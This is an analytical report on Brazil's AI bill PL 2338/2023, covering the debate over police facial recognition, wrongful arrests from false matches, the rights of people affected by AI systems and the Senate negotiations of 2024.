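The Senate's version lets police use facial recognition first and tell a judge immediately afterwards, which avoids the delay but removes prior control. The Coalition had criticised the authorisation instead of the exception, and so had given senators an argument for a change that made police use easier.

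### The case for police use

The most detailed defence of police use came in June 2022, after speakers at a hearing of the jurists' commission called for a ban. Brazil's federal police (Polícia Federal) called a ban radical and a step backwards in *Ofício nº 185/2022/DIREX/PF* (2022). They said that facial recognition helps find missing people and fugitives, identify killers and kidnappers, and fight trafficking and terrorism. They argued that the constitution also makes security a right and that no individual right is absolute. They favoured rules, audits and trained staff.

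They also warned against judging the technology by old results, because it was improving quickly. This is a fair point, since the British figure in the open letter was already about four years old, and a ban based only on error rates would no longer be justified if errors became rare.

The federal police also counted money already spent on facial recognition among the losses a ban would cause. This is a poor argument, because that money is gone whether or not the systems stay on, and a ban should be judged by future costs and benefits.

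Much of the submission describes searches of recorded images rather than live scanning. A federal police investigator submits an image, the software returns a ranked list of candidates, and a specialist examines them. The federal police said that an AI match alone must never be definitive proof for accusing someone of a crime or restricting their freedom. Searching a recorded image after a crime is not identification "in real time", so the Senate's prohibition would not affect much of this work even if it had no exceptions, whereas the 2022 letter's proposal would have ended it.

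Live scanning is easiest to defend when it only helps police carry out arrest warrants that a judge has already issued. Officers have long carried photographs of wanted people, and a system that immediately deletes every face that doesn't match could be seen as a faster way to check faces against those photographs.

Opponents can answer that the judge ordered the arrest of one person and said nothing about scanning the thousands who walk past the same camera. The open letter's signatories argued that constant mass surveillance would violate rights even if it never made a mistake. They also feared that people would censor themselves at protests and that governments would use the technology to persecute particular groups. Immediate deletion would reduce the first concern but do little about the second, because a government could add a list of activists to an existing system without installing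 new cameras. For people who fear such a change, a legal list of permitted purposes helps only to the extent that it is enforced.

### Errors and arrests

Brazilian police have stopped and jailed people because of false matches. Coding Rights described three early cases. On the second day of testing in Rio de Janeiro, police arrested a woman whom the system had confused with someone already in prison. A man from Piauí spent three days in jail after a false match and a transfer to the Federal District. Police in Salvador stopped a 25-year-old man with special needs after the system mistook him for a robbery suspect.

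Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) describes more recent false matches. In April 2025, police held an 80-year-old man for ten hours after a camera in a São Paulo health clinic matched him to a wanted rapist. In Sergipe, the system flagged the same woman twice at one event in 2024, the second time after she had already been cleared.

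The Senate text requires the responsible official to review the match, which is supposed to prevent this. But an officer in a crowd has much less time than the specialists in the federal police's procedure, and the ten hours in the police station suggest that a review can come too late to help.

Figures on how often matches are wrong vary widely. Nunes cited a police report on one day's use around Rio's Maracanã stadium, where 63% of the people detained had no warrant against them. The state's military police later gave a false positive rate of 10% for stops since the system began on 31 December 2023, Brasil de Fato reported from a state assembly hearing. The drop fits the federal police's claim about progress, but one day at a stadium is a small sample, and the later figure comes from the force that runs the system. Both figures cover only people whom police detained or stopped, so they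 leave out any false alerts that officers dismissed beforehand.

The most quoted evidence on race comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a research network on public security. In 2019 it recorded 151 arrests made with facial recognition in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba, and reported that about 90% of those arrested were black. Campaigners often cite this figure alongside studies showing that facial recognition makes more mistakes with black faces, especially women's.

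The two findings are different. The 90% figure includes correct matches, and it could result from who is on the watchlist or where the police put the cameras, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. It shows who bears the burden of the technology but doesn't explain why. If black Brazilians are overrepresented on the lists, better software would not reduce that burden, which makes the figure more awkward for the police than a claim that the software is faulty. But the figure cannot prove that the software is biased. Determining that would require error rates by race from the systems in use.

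Nunes said the police forces his project questioned did not count correct and incorrect matches, people stopped or faces captured. The federal police wanted audits, which cannot be done without these figures.

### Reach, cost and results

In May 2025, the Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC published a national survey of facial recognition. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that 23 of the 27 state-level governments replied to the researchers' requests for information, made between July and December 2024. The researchers counted at least 376 active projects in April 2025, which could monitor nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population. They also documented 24 failures.

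Police forces don't count their own mistakes, so the 24 failures are mostly cases that became public, and the true total must be higher. This weakens any argument that failures are very few for systems on that scale. CESeC had campaigned for a ban in 2022, but the survey's recommendations are mostly for regulation, including a national law and independent audits.

The systems are expensive. Transparência Brasil puts the cost of Smart Sampa, São Paulo's camera programme, at about R$10 million a month, and Bahia's spending since 2019 at R$600 million. It cites an estimate by O Panóptico, Nunes's monitoring project, that Bahia's money could have bought 1,500 ambulances or 300 emergency care units. The survey's total for the whole country was only R$160 million. These figures can't all cover the same thing, and part of the gap may come from contracts that combine facial recognition with ordinary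 cameras and other equipment.

Whether the systems are worth their cost depends partly on their effect on crime, since a city might reasonably pay R$10 million a month for a large fall in violence. Arrest totals cannot show such a fall, because police might have caught the same people anyway and arrests may not deter others. A convincing study would compare crime before and after cameras were installed, in places with and without them. O Panóptico found a low rate of correct matches in Bahia. This is evidence that the system works poorly, but it does not measure the effect on crime.

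### The dispute in the Chamber

The Coalition was still seeking a ban in July 2024, when it urged Congress to pass the bill and prohibit police use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. The Senate kept the exceptions, and the pressure in the Chamber was for looser restrictions.

On 26 November 2025 the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, said the Senate text was "too restrictive" and that limiting facial recognition would harm essential sectors such as public security. The Coalition and the Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira campaign replied in December in a statement that Transparência Brasil published. They said the bill's exceptions already covered every current use of the technology in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution, with no governance structure to control them.

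They are probably right about current police uses, mainly because of the exception for arrest warrants. If so, Ribeiro's complaint is hard to understand, unless he wants to remove the remaining conditions or protect uses outside policing. The claim about governance is slightly overstated, because the Senate text requires proportionality, judicial oversight and human review, though it sets no maximum error rate and does not make police publish their results.

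In 2022 the campaign's signatories, including Lavits, said that no legal or technical safeguard could remove the threat. By the time the two groups issued their December statement, even the Senate's limits were in danger. The statement still called these uses of biometric technology unconstitutional, but it asked Ribeiro to regulate them through "control mechanisms and limitations".

Ribeiro's own version was slow to appear. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote until the two houses could agree (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* adds that Ribeiro was still drafting his report. He was still rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil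 na nova economia digital* (2026).

Meanwhile, deputies advanced a separate bill on facial recognition, PL 1828/2023. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* describes the version ready for a vote in July 2026. The bill would allow facial recognition cameras in streets, public buildings, stations and train carriages, subject to rules on transparency and data security. A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or an authority, a time limit and an auditable record. The text also forbids "mass surveillance" but does not make clear how a live camera in a busy station could avoid it.

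The Senate received the bill from the Chamber and registered it on 1 September 2026 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023*, 2026). If it passes in that form, Brazil will have a specific federal law on facial recognition, as the original text of PL 2338 required. But the new law would permit the cameras in general terms, and Congress would still have to reconcile it with an AI law that prohibits live identification except in four situations.

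## Rights of affected people and the Senate bargain of 2024

PL 2338/2023 also gives people rights of their own. Article 5 of the original text, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), listed six for anyone whom an AI system affects:

- Information: notice, before using or contracting for a system, that it is automated, what it does, who operates it, what part humans play and what kinds of personal data it uses.
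- Explanation: an account of a decision, recommendation or prediction.
- Contestation: a challenge to a decision or prediction that has legal effects or significantly affects the person's interests.
- Human involvement: a human who decides or takes part in the decision, depending on the context and the state of the technology.
- Non-discrimination: the correction of bias, including indirect bias, where a neutral-looking criterion puts a particular group at a disadvantage without good reason.
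- Privacy: the protection of personal data under existing law.

People could exercise these rights against suppliers, which develop AI systems, and operators, which use them. Either could be a company or a public body, but someone using AI privately did not count as an operator. The rights applied at every level of risk, which Azevedo and colleagues welcomed in their 2023 technical note for the Coalition.

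### Disclosure, energy use and compensation

The note criticized the right to information as too narrow. The original text promised information before a person contracted for or used a system, which left out people scanned by facial recognition in the street and customers scored by a bank's software. The note called for informing everyone who interacts with a system or whose data it processes. It also warned against "opacity through transparency", where a company hands over so much material that nobody can read it.

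Their largest addition concerned government. Every public body that develops or uses AI would have to publish on its website, without waiting for a request:

- how the system works and what data it processes
- its potential risks
- who supplied it, how the body acquired it and what it cost
- who has access to the personal data
- the algorithmic impact assessment, if the system is high risk
- the energy it has used since the start of its life cycle
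- how to contest its use or ask for human review

The case for this proposal is strong because taxpayers pay for these systems and can rarely choose another welfare office. But it makes no exception for fraud detection, where publishing a system's logic could help people evade the checks. Publishing the price, the supplier and the impact assessment is much less likely to help them do so.

The paper also argues that regulators should be able to audit systems regardless of trade secrets, and to accredit outside researchers to access audit data. It cites Twitter's image-cropping software, where users first noticed a bias towards white faces and independent researchers later confirmed it. The paper's draft wording is more cautious than its argument, opening trade secrets only where strictly necessary and where the regulator has a well-founded suspicion of a violation.

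On the environment, they proposed that suppliers and operators document and disclose the energy, water and other resources their systems use, and what they do to reduce the impact. They cited a Google data centre in Uruguay that could use up to 7.6 million litres of water a day in summer, as much drinking water as 55,000 people use. The proposal's weakness is that it covers every operator, including small shops that rent a chatbot and have no way to measure the water use of a data centre abroad. The duty would make more sense for the companies that train and host the models.

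The authors also wanted developers of generative AI to report how many people they employed to label data and moderate content, and those workers' pay and conditions. These demands are close to the views in the foreword that Fernanda Bruno of Lavits co-signed in 2024.

The original text already went much further on compensation than PL 21/2020, under which victims generally had to prove fault. Suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems would be liable without fault. For other systems, the law would presume fault unless the company proved that it had acted carefully.

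Azevedo and colleagues still objected that fault would remain the general rule, although Brazil's Civil Code already imposes liability without fault for inherently risky activities. They also objected to a clause that made each company liable only for its share of the damage, since victims can hardly determine each company's share in a long chain of suppliers.

The second objection is stronger. If a supplier caused 70% of a loss and an operator 30%, the victim might have to bring two claims and get expert evidence on the split. Joint liability would let her recover the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide it between themselves. The paper did not propose this or any other replacement wording, so its demand on liability was less specific than its other demands.

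### What the Senate changed

The Senate kept all six rights but reserved three mainly for high-risk systems. The table shows both versions and the changes that Coalizão Direitos na Rede requested in an August 2025 paper for deputies.

| Right | Original text | Senate text | Coalition's request in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All systems | All systems, except those used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence | Add the system's capabilities and limits, and a way to refuse the use of one's data for training |
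| Explanation | All systems | High-risk systems, respecting trade secrets | Extend to any system shown to cause danger or harm |
| Contestation | Decisions with legal or significant effects | High-risk systems; includes asking for a review | Extend to any system shown to cause danger or harm |
| Human involvement | All systems | Human review for high-risk systems | All systems |
| Non-discrimination | All systems | All systems | No change |
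| Privacy | All systems | All systems | No change |

The Senate text gives these rights to groups as well as individuals, as the Coalition wanted in 2023, and allows people to defend them in court individually or collectively.

The Coalition called the list of rights non-negotiable, but by 2025 it accepted that rights should vary with risk. This is reasonable for the right to an explanation, since few people need one for a song recommendation. It is harder to reconcile with the demand for human involvement in every system's decisions, which would include song recommendations.

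The paper is also inconsistent about a clause that tied rights to the state of the technology. The Coalition wanted to delete the clause, arguing that a system is not fit for use if its makers cannot provide a minimal explanation. But the Coalition left the same qualification in the article on human review and included it in its own proposed right to human involvement.

The Coalition also wanted to keep a high-risk system off the market if human oversight was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The Senate text accepts other effective measures in such cases. The Coalition's rule would prevent developers from avoiding oversight by claiming it is impractical, but it could also block emergency braking in a self-driving car, which has to act before anyone can intervene.

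Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, raised practical doubts at the Senate AI committee's hearing of 2 July 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). He said that explaining how a system weighs information can reveal intellectual property, and that an explanation that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. He also feared that it could cost more to monitor systems that change daily than to run them. These are good reasons for detailed regulations, but a short explanation of why a person lost a benefit need not reveal the system's code.

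### A refused benefit claim

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit, and the agency's software refuses her because two databases give different addresses for her.

Under the original text, the agency would have had to tell her beforehand that it would use software in the decision. After the refusal, she could demand an explanation, learn about the address check, contest the result and ask for human involvement. If the check mostly excluded people from favelas without formal street addresses, she could also allege indirect discrimination.

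The Coalition's 2023 proposal would have added "review" to the article 5 list, which would have made clear that a human could reopen the decision. The applicant or her lawyer could also look up the supplier, the contract price and the impact assessment on the agency's website. She sees only her own refusal, but the impact assessment might show that the agency bought the software despite knowing about the address problem.

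The Senate text would protect people fairly well when an agency uses AI to assess their eligibility for welfare. This use was on the original high-risk list, which the Senate largely restored, so they should keep the rights to an explanation, to challenge the decision and to human review. The explanation would be free and in plain language, but the agency could withhold trade secrets, and regulators would still have to set a deadline for the agency to respond.

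Someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system would have much weaker rights than someone affected by a high-risk system, because the Senate took credit scoring off the high-risk list. The bill would entitle them to know that they were dealing with AI, and to privacy and non-discrimination, but not to an explanation. Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, though not necessarily by a human.

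The Coalition's 2025 proposal would give a person refused credit an explanation if she could show danger or actual harm. But she might need the explanation to show that the refusal had harmed her unlawfully. Putting credit scoring back on the list of high-risk systems, which the Coalition also requested, would help her more.

### The negotiations from July to December

At the 2 July hearing, Gomes said that Brazil was ready to vote on the bill. He read out a revised version two days later, but the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, put off the vote. In an October leaflet, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) urged Congress to move ahead with the 4 July version. It praised the version's rules to reduce the risk of mass job displacement and its requirement that developers get artists' consent and pay them.

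The next version came on 28 November. By then, the industry confederation CNI was trying to remove the protections for workers, according to an opinion article in Brasil de Fato by Jonas Valente and Helena Martins of the communication rights group Diracom. Technology companies argued that the rules would hinder innovation, and platforms and allies of former president Jair Bolsonaro attacked the duties on social networks. The federal government had quietly supported the bill, but Valente and Martins wrote that it too began pushing for a weaker text once its economic and industry ministries joined the talks.

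This account comes from campaigners for a stronger law, so it is better evidence of what they saw than of CNI's reasons. Data Privacy Brasil, a Coalition member, gave a similar account in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), reporting attempts to delete the copyright chapter, exempt more development and prototyping from impact assessments, and drop the rule on recommendation systems.

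| Provision | Last in | Gone by |
|---|---|---|
| Measures against mass dismissals | 4 July version | 28 November version |
| Human review of automated decisions about workers | 4 July version | 28 November version |
| Risk to information integrity as a criterion for high risk | Text before the 5 December deal | 5 December version |
| Developers' duty to reduce foreseeable risks before sale (article 31) | Text before the 5 December deal | 5 December version |
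| Recommendation systems on the high-risk list | 28 November version | Senate text of 10 December |

The 28 November version also let more projects qualify for simplified duties, including those "of public interest", a phrase so broad that an agency could try to use it for the benefit software above. But industry did not get everything it wanted. The copyright rules survived, and regulators kept the power to add new uses to the high-risk list, although some negotiators had tried to close the list.

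The committee was due to vote on 3 December, and amendments were still arriving. There were 149 by 28 November, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), and those filed for the full Senate's vote on 10 December are numbered from 200. On 5 December the government and the opposition made a deal over information integrity, which the bill defines as the result of an environment that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information. Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, said he feared for freedom of expression.

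He had a point about the criterion for high risk, because it could have led regulators to judge whether a system endangered reliable information, and governments have an interest in that judgment. But article 31 also covered fundamental rights, the environment and free expression, so deleting the whole article removed much more than the disputed phrase. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, called the deleted provision somewhat confused but said its removal did not harm the principle of information integrity, according to an Agência Brasil report that Brasil de Fato republished. Gomes kept information integrity among the bill's foundations.

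The deal allowed the committee to approve the bill by a symbolic vote, in which senators do not register individual positions.

### Why the Coalition supported a text it criticised

The Coalition published an alert on 29 November about setbacks, threats and guarantees of rights in the bill. On 3 December, its representative Paula Guedes told the Senate's human rights committee that the 28 November version contained the "minimum necessary". She listed the bans, the open high-risk list, impact assessments, a system of regulators, and provisions on work, sustainability and copyright. She also complained that the text had lost substance with each new report, mainly because of lobbying by large technology companies and industry (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

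She supported it mainly because AI was already doing harm and voluntary principles had not stopped it. She compared the bill to Brazil's consumer code, which people had also predicted would hold the country back. In July she had also cited a European Commission study that expected only 5–15% of AI systems to be high risk, with extra costs of 5–10% outside sectors that already had similar obligations. Brazil's list of high-risk systems is different, so its share may differ too, and 10% is a real cost for a start-up. Still, the figures weaken the claim that the law would burden AI companies in general.

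Waiting was also risky if every version was weaker than the last. Data Privacy Brasil supported the 28 November text, despite what it called setbacks for workers, because the text balanced innovation with fundamental rights and kept the risk-based approach. André Fernandes, whose institute IP.rec belongs to the Coalition, told Brasil de Fato that the controls were only "partially sufficient" because many binding rules had become good practices. After the 5 December deal, he said the cuts on information integrity were a problem but might make little difference in the end.

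The argument against this choice is that negotiators have little reason to concede anything to a group that will support the bill anyway. The "minimum necessary" of 3 December included recommendation systems on the high-risk list. A week later the Senate had removed them, and Guedes told Brasil de Fato that the approved text guaranteed the minimum and that the Chamber could deal with further issues. Data Privacy Brasil had protected itself better by explicitly tying its support to the text of 28 November.

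A weak law can also be worse than a delay if it gives companies legal cover and Congress a reason to consider the matter closed. Valente and Martins warned that advanced safeguards would achieve little if they applied to only a few systems.

On balance, the Coalition's choice was defensible. The Senate text gives people rights they could enforce in court and has a high-risk list that can grow, and nothing in the negotiations suggests that senators would have passed a stronger bill in 2025. But the Coalition could have named a few provisions whose removal would end its support. Lavits did not sign any of these statements in its own name, so they do not show whether it agreed with the choice.

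### Who was heard

Civil society groups got into the July hearings partly by asking to be invited. On 2 July, Guedes thanked Senator Alessandro Vieira for requesting extra names and his colleagues for accepting them. The nine guests that day included the trade union federation CUT, Reporters Without Borders and two business associations, making the hearing much better balanced than the previous day's on risk classification. Senado Federal's records list a vice-president of a technology industry council in Washington as a guest at another hearing.

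Gomes told the 2 July hearing that the debate since the jurists' commission had included hundreds of public hearings. The official record lists 14 for his committee, so he was probably counting other events too. The timing matters more than the number, because senators, ministries and the rapporteur negotiated the November changes after the committee's hearings had ended. Guedes and a labour prosecutor addressed the human rights committee on 3 December, the same morning the AI committee was due to vote on the bill. Groups that had already complained that they could not follow the AI committee's internal work had good reason to think this was too late.

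### The bill in the Chamber

In November 2025, three months after the Coalition's paper on rights, the internet steering committee CGI.br called on deputies to keep and strengthen the risk classes and the transparency rules. In a 2026 technical note, CGI.br repeated these points and asked for enough time between the release of the rapporteur's text and the vote, a sensible request after the rush of late 2024.

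By mid-July 2026, after the delay in June, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

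Some of the Coalition's demands are also advancing separately from PL 2338/2023. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that provides for human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

News searches for November and early December 2026 found no report of a vote on PL 2338. The technology bill then awaiting a vote in the Chamber was a different one, which would give the competition authority more power over large digital platforms (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). If deputies amend PL 2338, whether to restore what the Coalition lost or to loosen the text further, it will have to return to the Senate.
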